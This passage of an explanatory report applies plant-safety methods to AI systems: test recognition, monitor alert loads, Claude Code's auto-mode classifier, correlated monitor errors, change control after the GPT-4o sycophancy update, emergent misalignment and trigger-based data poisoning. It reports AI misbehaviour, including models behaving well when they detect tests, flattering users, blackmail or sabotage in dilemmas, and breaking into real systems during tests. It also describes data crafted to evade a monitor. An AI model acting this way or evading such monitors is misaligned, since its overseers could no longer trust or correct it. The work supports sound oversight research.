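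Tests must also resemble real use, which becomes harder when a model can recognise them. Suppose that a model identifies a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those:

*measured failure rate = (1 − r) × real failure rate*

If it identifies 80 percent of them, a measured rate of 1 percent means a real rate of 5 percent. If it identifies all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the real rate is.

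The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 percent of samples of Mythos 5's written reasoning, but much more often with the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60 percent to almost zero is an improvement in behaviour. A model that recognises a simulation might also attack a target only because the target isn't real, which would bias results the other way. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent is especially hard to interpret.

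### Inputs without a scale

Engineers who have run a reactor at 1,000 and 1,060 °F have a reasonable idea of how it will behave at 1,030 °F. Requests in ordinary language can't be placed on a scale like this. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, and two requests with no words in common can be equivalent. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a language model to stay within its tested range.

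Developers can convert text to numbers and measure how far a new request is from the tested ones. This may catch an unfamiliar language or subject, but two requests can be close on this measure and still get very different responses. Plants have the same problem, as with the changed catalyst recipe at Moerdijk, but it is much milder than in language models because a plant has a limited number of temperatures and pressures, and most of its responses change gradually.

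Hostile users make test results a less reliable guide to how often a model will fail. Some people search for requests that defeat a model's safeguards and publish what they find, a problem that a refinery doesn't have with its crude oil. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and one of them causes a failure. If someone posts a request that defeats the safeguards, and it comes to make up one in every thousand requests, there will be about 1,000 failures a day, even though the tests were accurate for the requests people used to make.

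A limit on actions avoids both problems if software outside the model enforces it. If a system can send only acne prescriptions to the pharmacy, a patient can't get a heart drug from it, whatever they type. The patient might still lie to get an unsuitable acne treatment, so the limit restricts the possible harm but doesn't eliminate it.

Operating limits offer less protection when the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. Spending caps and network rules don't help there, so the operator has to depend on the model's training and on programs that check its output. Narrow permissions also make a system less useful. A prescribing system can work from a short list, but people value a general assistant because it can do tasks nobody listed in advance. Operating limits therefore suit agents with defined jobs much better than general chatbots.

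### Borrowing from other industries

Several researchers have proposed that AI companies adopt methods from older hazardous industries. *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques for finding and judging risks. One is bow-tie analysis, which puts a dangerous event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes and preventive measures on one side and its consequences and remedies on the other.

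*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to operating limits. It proposes that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then turn that into paired measurements of risk, such as the score on a test of hacking ability, and of how well the safeguards work. If the risk measurement passes its threshold, the safeguard measurement must reach a set level. This is useful because it attaches a required response to each number, which Marathon failed to do at Martinez. But the numbers are only as reliable as the tests that produce them, and many would apply to a model as a whole, not to what it is doing at a given moment.

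A plant's ladder of limits could fill that gap. For a coding agent that needs to download software, it might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Step | What it marks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | Under two hours and $20 | Normal work |
| Standard limit | Four hours, or ten failed attempts at the same step | A person checks whether the task is possible |
| Critical limit | Any attempt to create an account or contact a stranger | The software suspends the task until a person has reviewed it |
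| Automatic block | A connection to a site not on the list | The network refuses it, whatever the agent or its user wants |

The limit in the second row would have been useful in July, when the instructions given to some of AISI's agents made their tasks seem impossible. Operators can also set such limits tightly, because suspending a coding agent usually causes only a delay, unlike tripping a refinery unit. But if the agent is changing a live system, such as a payment database or a plant, stopping halfway may be worse than finishing, so its operator needs a tested way to undo the work or bring it to a safe stopping point.

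## Can monitoring of AI systems avoid the failures of plant alarms?

A limit that suspends an agent's task until a person reviews it works only if someone has time to do so. Harmful use of AI models is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce far more false alerts than real ones. At a large service, these alerts could overwhelm reviewers even on an ordinary day. Plant methods can prevent much of this overload if software handles most alerts and people see only a few.

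### What monitors read

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that checks what a model receives, produces or does. What it reads affects which responses make sense:

| What the monitor reads | Example of an alert | What the alert could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | A reply begins to give instructions for a weapon | The software stops the reply |
| Actions through tools | An agent is about to delete files that other people use | The software blocks the command, and the agent looks for another way |
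| Written reasoning | An agent writes that it will hide a failed test | The task pauses while a person compares the reasoning with the actions |
| Internal activations | A reading linked to a dangerous subject passes a threshold | A slower, more accurate monitor checks the exchange |

An agent can send a confidential file to a stranger in seconds, and nobody can get it back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore scored monitors on timing, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had finished. When the harm built up over several requests, all 17 monitor versions tested timed their flags poorly, although some were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A reviewer who needs ten minutes would usually be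 too late as well, so the software has to block irreversible actions before it asks the reviewer about them.

### The alert load

Suppose that a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest:

*false alerts = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000*

Reviewers then face about 5,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 835 hours to review, which would occupy more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would review 48 alerts per shift and see a real one about once every 12 shifts.

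A monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would produce only one more alert. The number of alerts depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. For half the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall from 5,000 in a million to about 9 in a million.

Tests of monitors often assume that harm is much more common than in the example above. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise trouble in advance, assumes that 8 percent of cases are unethical, which is 8,000 times the rate of harm in the example. Even at that rate, no model it tested caught at least three quarters of the unethical cases while being right in at least 70 percent of its flags. Pramod and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting how much a monitor catches at a fixed false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on how common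 harm is. But they allow a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent, which would mean 100,000 false alerts a day in the example.

### Adding a second check

A company can have a second program check every alert before a person sees it. Suppose that this program dismisses 95 percent of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10 percent of the real ones. The last row shows what happens if it resembles the first monitor so closely that it dismisses only half of the false alerts:

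| Arrangement | Alerts for people | Real alerts among them | Harmful sessions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5,009 | 9 | 1 | 835 hours |
| With a second check | 258 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 43 hours |
| With a second check that repeats many of the first one's errors | 2,508 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 418 hours |

The second check cuts the work by about 95 percent but almost doubles the number of harmful sessions that nobody sees. It can't recover the session that the first monitor missed, because it examines only alerts. Engineers should therefore give the first monitor a low threshold for flagging sessions.

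Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an arrangement like this in its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions in place of the user. Its first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

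At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions during a long task has a 33 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent.

Some deployed filters refuse far less. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons, using a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran it as a shadow deployment, recording what the filter would do without letting it act. A first stage that reads the model's activations escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. An earlier version had refused 0.38 percent.

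Out of a million exchanges, the new system would send 55,000 to its second stage and refuse 500, or 0.05 percent, without a person having to review any of them first. Some of those refusals are correct, so the share of harmless exchanges refused should be no higher than about 0.05 percent. But the system covers a narrow subject, and a company that watches for many kinds of harm would have to add up the false alerts from all its filters.

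### What people catch

Human review is an imperfect last safeguard. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve each risky action, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97 percent of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the actions were probably safe.

A test with planted dangerous commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however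 long the session had been.

Real users would presumably do better than the testers, who had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Full-time reviewers with ten minutes for each alert presumably would too. But if the reviewers recognised real alerts only as often as the testers did, they would catch about one of the nine in the example.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

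The classifier does much worse when it's unclear what the user has authorised. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The results differ greatly from Anthropic's:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
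|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Real actions by Anthropic's staff and their agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous scenarios | 81% | 19.8% |

Another AI model judged most of the ambiguous cases, with some human checking, and the scenarios are harder than ordinary work. Still, the result fits Anthropic's analysis. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Manual review might do better in such cases, because users know what they meant. Users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. An agent that asks one clear question about a plan may therefore get a more careful answer than one that asks 50 questions about individual commands.

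### Alert fatigue in security teams

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have long had the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, identifies the rarity of real attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue. It suggests measuring fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate and the decline in decision quality.

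*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reports measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49 percent correctly detected suspicious activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove those alerts unless it also had information about that reason. AI monitors will encounter similar cases, such as a security researcher asking an agent to attack the researcher's own test server.

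Surveys suggest that many teams don't keep up:

- In Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), 73 percent of security practitioners named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64 percent a year earlier. The share who met them very frequently rose from 13 to 20 percent.
- In a survey of 250 security professionals, respondents said that their teams left an average of 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated, and 60 percent said that such an alert had later become a serious incident (Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026)).

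Security companies sponsored or ran both surveys, and the answers are self-reported, so the results are better evidence of a widespread complaint than of exact rates.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that 79 percent used AI tools but only 36 percent had built them into a defined workflow. A team without one may never have decided which alerts the AI can close by itself.

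### Plant methods for AI alerts

Claude Code already follows the rule that every alarm needs an action. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, a person takes over, or the process ends if the agent is running unattended. The crew at Martinez had no such rule for when to stop trying.

A false block usually requires one more attempt by the agent and no human time. But the threshold of 20 blocks may be too low for very long tasks, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions.

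Grouping repeated alerts takes more care in AI monitoring than in a plant. Repeats of a plant alarm usually add little information, but an account that sets off several alerts in an hour may be more suspicious than one that sets off a single alert. Software should therefore combine an account's alerts into one case and record how many there were.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this idea on eight sets of security alerts from one company network and four test networks. They ranked an alert higher if it was rare, irregular or severe, and also if the same computer had produced many alerts, or many kinds of alert, within a short time. A randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent when they ranked by severity alone. The method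 needs no training data, but it may work less well for AI services, where one person can spread requests over several accounts.

Alerts can also be set according to the task, as state-based alarms are set according to a plant's operating state. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in one general exam but 26.05 percent of those in a much harder one. A university chemistry department would therefore get many more false alerts than a school. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies monitors that read the activations of Google's model. It measures false alerts separately for different kinds of traffic, such as short requests that tend to cause them and long ordinary requests. These separate measurements show where a monitor needs a different threshold or a more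 capable second check.

The danger is that exceptions stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack. Dhananjeyan and U explain that nobody is responsible for removing an exception once someone has added it to deal with noise.

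Claude Code's users make exceptions too. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran it from the command line had created standing permissions that let the agent run practically any command. Auto mode ignores such broad permissions, but an expiry date would help with narrower ones, as it does with shelved plant alarms.

### The worst ten minutes

The 5,009 daily alerts average about 35 every ten minutes. Suppose the company keeps 40 reviewers on duty around the clock, each of whom handles one alert in that time. If a news story then triples the number of alerts for an hour, 105 arrive every ten minutes and 65 have to wait. By the end of the hour, 390 are waiting. Once alerts return to their usual rate, the reviewers can clear only five of these every ten minutes, so they need another 13 hours to catch up.

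That hour adds only 0.3 percent to the month's alerts, so a monthly average would hide it, as it did with plant alarms. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) likewise attributes security teams' overload to the pattern in which alerts arrive rather than to the content of individual alerts.

A company could therefore set a target for the longest wait in the busiest ten minutes, as well as for the monthly average. It also needs a planned response for when the wait gets too long, such as pausing new agent tasks or temporarily withdrawing risky permissions, much as a refinery crew could put a unit into circulation.

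### Shared blind spots

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, whereas a chemical process can't change its behavior in response to being monitored by a pressure gauge. A monitor built from a similar model may also miss the same errors as the model it monitors.

The simplest form of monitoring is a model checking its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes right after the model had taken the action. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, so starting a new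 conversation for the review is an easy improvement.

In auto mode, Anthropic also hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But the classifier's two stages receive the same material and almost the same instructions, so the second may repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

Monitoring an AI system with another company's model doesn't guarantee that the two will make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great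 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Exam questions are only indirect evidence about monitors. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would sometimes choose the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to monitoring, because it compares AI judges that grade work against written criteria. Language models and a different kind of AI judge made many of the same errors, so using one to check the other helped little. The comparison included only two judges that weren't language models.

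A shared weakness can greatly reduce the protection that a second monitor adds. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful sessions and that the company acts if either raises an alert. If they err independently, 1 percent of harmful sessions get past both, which is one session every ten days in the example. If the second monitor misses half of the sessions that the first one misses, 5 percent get past both, or one every two days. In either case, the company would have to handle nearly twice as many false alerts as with one monitor, but the shared weakness would remove much of the benefit, as a shared sensor does in a plant.

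Monitors that work in different ways seem less likely to make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between a monitor reading the model's activations and a separate classifier reading the text than between two text classifiers. Combining the activation monitor with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than either could alone.

A program much simpler than a language model can also help detect failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared how well a language-model judge and a program that uses word counts and decision trees found tasks that agents had wrongly reported as successful. For the same amount of human review, the simpler program found four to eight times as many of these failures. When it flagged 10 percent of tasks, half of its flags were correct, so at least 5 percent of all tasks were such failures. Where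 failures are much rarer, a much larger share of its flags would be false.

A company can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by giving both the same planted cases. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 and their misses are independent, about 10 cases should get past both. If 50 do, the second monitor adds much less protection than one would expect from its own miss rate.

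## Can plant-style change control work for AI model updates?

A monitor tuned to one version of a model may work badly with the next, so companies also have to control how they change their AI systems. Plants do this through a process called management of change (MOC). AI developers can borrow most of this process, and they can test a change far more thoroughly than a refinery can. Their main difficulty is deciding which changes to exempt from it, because very small changes can have wide effects.

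### What counts as a change

The behaviour of an AI service depends on more than the model's weights. It also depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on the serving software that runs the model on the company's computers. Few changes to any of these clearly qualify as a replacement in kind:

| Change | Example | Replacement in kind? |
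|---|---|---|
| New weights | The supplier releases a new version | No |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | A bank trains the model on its past emails | No |
| System prompt | A new line asks for shorter answers | Only for trivial edits, such as a corrected phone number |
| Tools | The agent can now issue refunds | Not if the agent can do something new |
| Serving software | The company moves the model to a different chip | Only if tests show equivalent outputs |
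| Users | Schoolchildren start using a tool meant for accountants | No, although nobody has altered the system |

A second copy of the same weights on an identical server qualifies as a replacement in kind. A computer can confirm that the two files match exactly, which is a more complete check than anyone can make on two valves.

Repeating an old fine-tuning recipe on a new model is not a replacement in kind. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. A company that reuses its training examples on a supplier's new model therefore can't count on getting the old behaviour back.

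### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked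 beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update went through a series of checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Did not stop it; they mostly concerned malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
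| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings to help judge the trial. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial because of the fault it needed to find. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, whose judgement was a more independent check.

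The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault lasting less than a week could still affect many people.

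OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned an optional early trial for some releases. A plant-style rule could be stricter by requiring staff to turn each tester's objection into a test before release. In this case, they could easily have given both versions the same bad plans and compared how often each praised them.

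OpenAI also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. Nobody had proposed this change in use, and reviewers of the new weights would have missed it unless they also asked who was using the model and for what.

### Faults outside the weights

In August and September 2025, Claude models gave worse answers for weeks, although their weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the serving software.

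The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Under a plant's rules, the traffic change would probably have counted as normal operation.

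Another fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last fault was in the software that chooses the model's next token, which is a word or part of a word. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely token. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which now began to drop good tokens unpredictably, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

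Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On 9 September the company's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved, but three days later it added that one had also affected Claude Opus 3.

Anthropic responded by making its quality tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. His criticism is fair for the token bug, because a unit test can check that the software never drops the most likely token, whereas a quality test has to detect the effect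 across thousands of answers that vary even without the bug.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar trouble again in 2026. In March the company lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and a separate bug made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests only after users complained. One of those tests showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company withdrew the length limit four days after its release.

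Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually releases changes that could make the agent less capable. In effect, it no longer treats prompt edits as replacements in kind, the like-for-like swaps that plants exempt from change review.

### Small changes with wide effects

Engineers can often tell from a plant's drawings which equipment a modification might affect, but there are no such drawings to show which of a model's behaviours fine-tuning might affect. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues extended this result to other kinds of training. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow task a model was trained on is called emergent misalignment.

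The flawed code alone did not cause the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a control experiment in which the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The model then showed essentially no broad misbehaviour. A reviewer who read only the answers in the training data could therefore miss the difference between a dangerous set and a harmless one.

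The change to the weights can also be tiny. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that alters a table of weights, *W*, by the product of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

*new W = W + b × aᵀ*

A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers, but 10,000 are enough to specify the change. Before publishing the original discovery, researchers surveyed experts, who had not expected anything like it.

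*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. Researchers could train a model to misbehave only in the narrow subject, but they had to add a special penalty during training. General misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small changes to the model's weights.

The size of the effect is disputed. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that in one replication on an open model, only about 6 percent of answers were bad, and argues that the original study's larger figures depended on the researchers' choice of questions. Even 6 percent would be unacceptable in a service with millions of users, though ordinary requests would probably produce fewer bad answers than questions written to reveal them.

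### When screened data still causes harm

A company might respond by inspecting training data before using it, much as a plant checks a delivery of catalyst. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of such screening in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, and let it practise against the monitor. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Accidental faults wouldn't be crafted to evade the monitor, but the result shows that data can pass a screen and still do harm, as the new catalyst at Moerdijk did despite meeting its specification.

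Even a screen that judged each training example perfectly could miss effects that depend on the mixture of examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on "poisoned" examples that all shared a trigger, such as the user name Michael. In one experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael, with no German in them. A second model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists for other users were added to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

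They found the same pattern in other settings. The figures show how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present:

| Trait | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads a marked digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. Suppose that the trait's strength is the sum of one effect from the task, such as listing numbers, and one from the trigger. The poisoned examples establish only that

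*task + trigger = 1*

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and training tends to attribute most of the trait to the task. The trait then seldom appears when Michael asks for something else. The clean examples have the same task without the trigger or the trait, so they add

*task = 0*

and the whole effect must come from the trigger.

The experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. But they show that a company can test one batch of data, find no effect, add a second, harmless batch, and get a model with a hidden fault. Reviewers therefore need to test the final model as well as each change that went into it. OpenAI's update had already had the same problem, with reward signals that looked good individually but caused trouble together.

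### Training that carries over well

Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone or sabotage work to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

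In a very different set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the dilemmas as 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and they produced better behaviour in a separate, broader assessment.

Training directly on cases like the test also made the test less useful for finding remaining problems, because it lowered the measured rate without improving the results of audits that used other situations. For a change review, developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and let someone else choose them.

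Training on good principles still doesn't protect a model from every later change. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not prevent emergent misalignment after a model learned to cheat on its tasks. Developers therefore have to test even a well-trained model again after the next round of training.

### A review form for a customer-service agent

Suppose that an online shop has an AI agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds of up to $50. The supplier is about to withdraw the current model, version 4, and the shop wants to move to version 5. It would also like to tell the agent to write shorter replies. The shop's form for the first change might look like this:

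| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Version 4 to version 5. Shorter replies need a separate form |
| What stays the same? | System prompt, tools, refund limit and customers |
| Why now? | The supplier withdraws version 4 in 90 days |
| What could go wrong? | Undeserved refunds, promises outside the returns policy, agreement with false claims, distressed customers not reaching a person |
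| Tests before release | Both versions write the next reply in 3,000 past conversations, and staff compare 200 pairs without knowing which version wrote which |
| Pass mark | No undeserved refunds, no more policy errors than version 4, and a test for every objection that staff raise |
| Rollout | 1% of conversations for a week, 10% for the next week, then all |
| Limit outside the model | Software stops version 5's refunds at $500 a day in the first week |
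| Rollback | The duty manager restores version 4 after any serious error, without asking permission |
| What rollback can't undo | Refunds paid, promises made, bad advice followed |
| Procedures and training | Staff learn what is new, and engineers retest the monitor's alert threshold |
| Approval | The head of customer service and an engineer who did not work on the update |
| Expiry | Approval ends if the supplier alters version 5 |

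The refund cap matters because the first week's trial can't prove much. Version 5 handles 1 percent of conversations that week, or 700. Even if none contains a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.43 percent, or 43 serious errors a day once the agent handles every conversation. If the second week's 7,000 conversations also contain none, that upper bound falls to about four a day. Until then, the cap limits the loss to $500 a day, a tenth of the cost of 100 refunds of $50.

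The expiry rule addresses the problem with the reused variance at Torrance. The separate form for shorter replies makes it easier to find the cause of a fault, but the shop also has to test the two changes together. Two changes produce only four combinations, including the current setup, but five produce 32, so a company that combines many changes has to choose which combinations to test.

### Copies, trials and rollback

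An AI developer can run such tests because it can copy a model exactly, whereas a refinery can't build a second cracker to see how a new catalyst behaves. The developer can run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests without acting on either one's answers.

Testing both versions on the same requests also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on some task from 80 to 77 percent. If the versions got different requests, the developer would need about 2,900 for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If both get the same requests, about 600 can be enough, provided that 5 percent fail only with the new version and 2 percent only with the old.

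Developers can also record what a model did in more detail than any plant records its operators' decisions. After finding that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

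Rollback is usually quick, but it restores only the software. One of those incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. By then, correcting the test's network settings could not undo the access to someone else's system. A developer also cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights. The shop in the example can no longer return to version 4 after 90 days, when the supplier withdraws it, so the shop should begin the trial early.

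A faulty model can also affect its successors if it writes their training data or code. This could be hard to notice, since nothing in the lists from the German number experiment revealed the trait. This kind of transfer seems to require two models that start from the same weights, but a developer's next model is often a further-trained version of the last one.

### Rules for changing AI systems

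The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a maker could retrain a program that reads X-rays on images from a new scanner, as long as the program still finds a set share of tumours. Plant operators have similar freedom within established limits. This approach works best for a device with one job and a clear measure of success, and would be much harder to apply to a general assistant.

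The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Defining the term by a change's effects is sensible, but somebody must first recognise that a change could have those effects.

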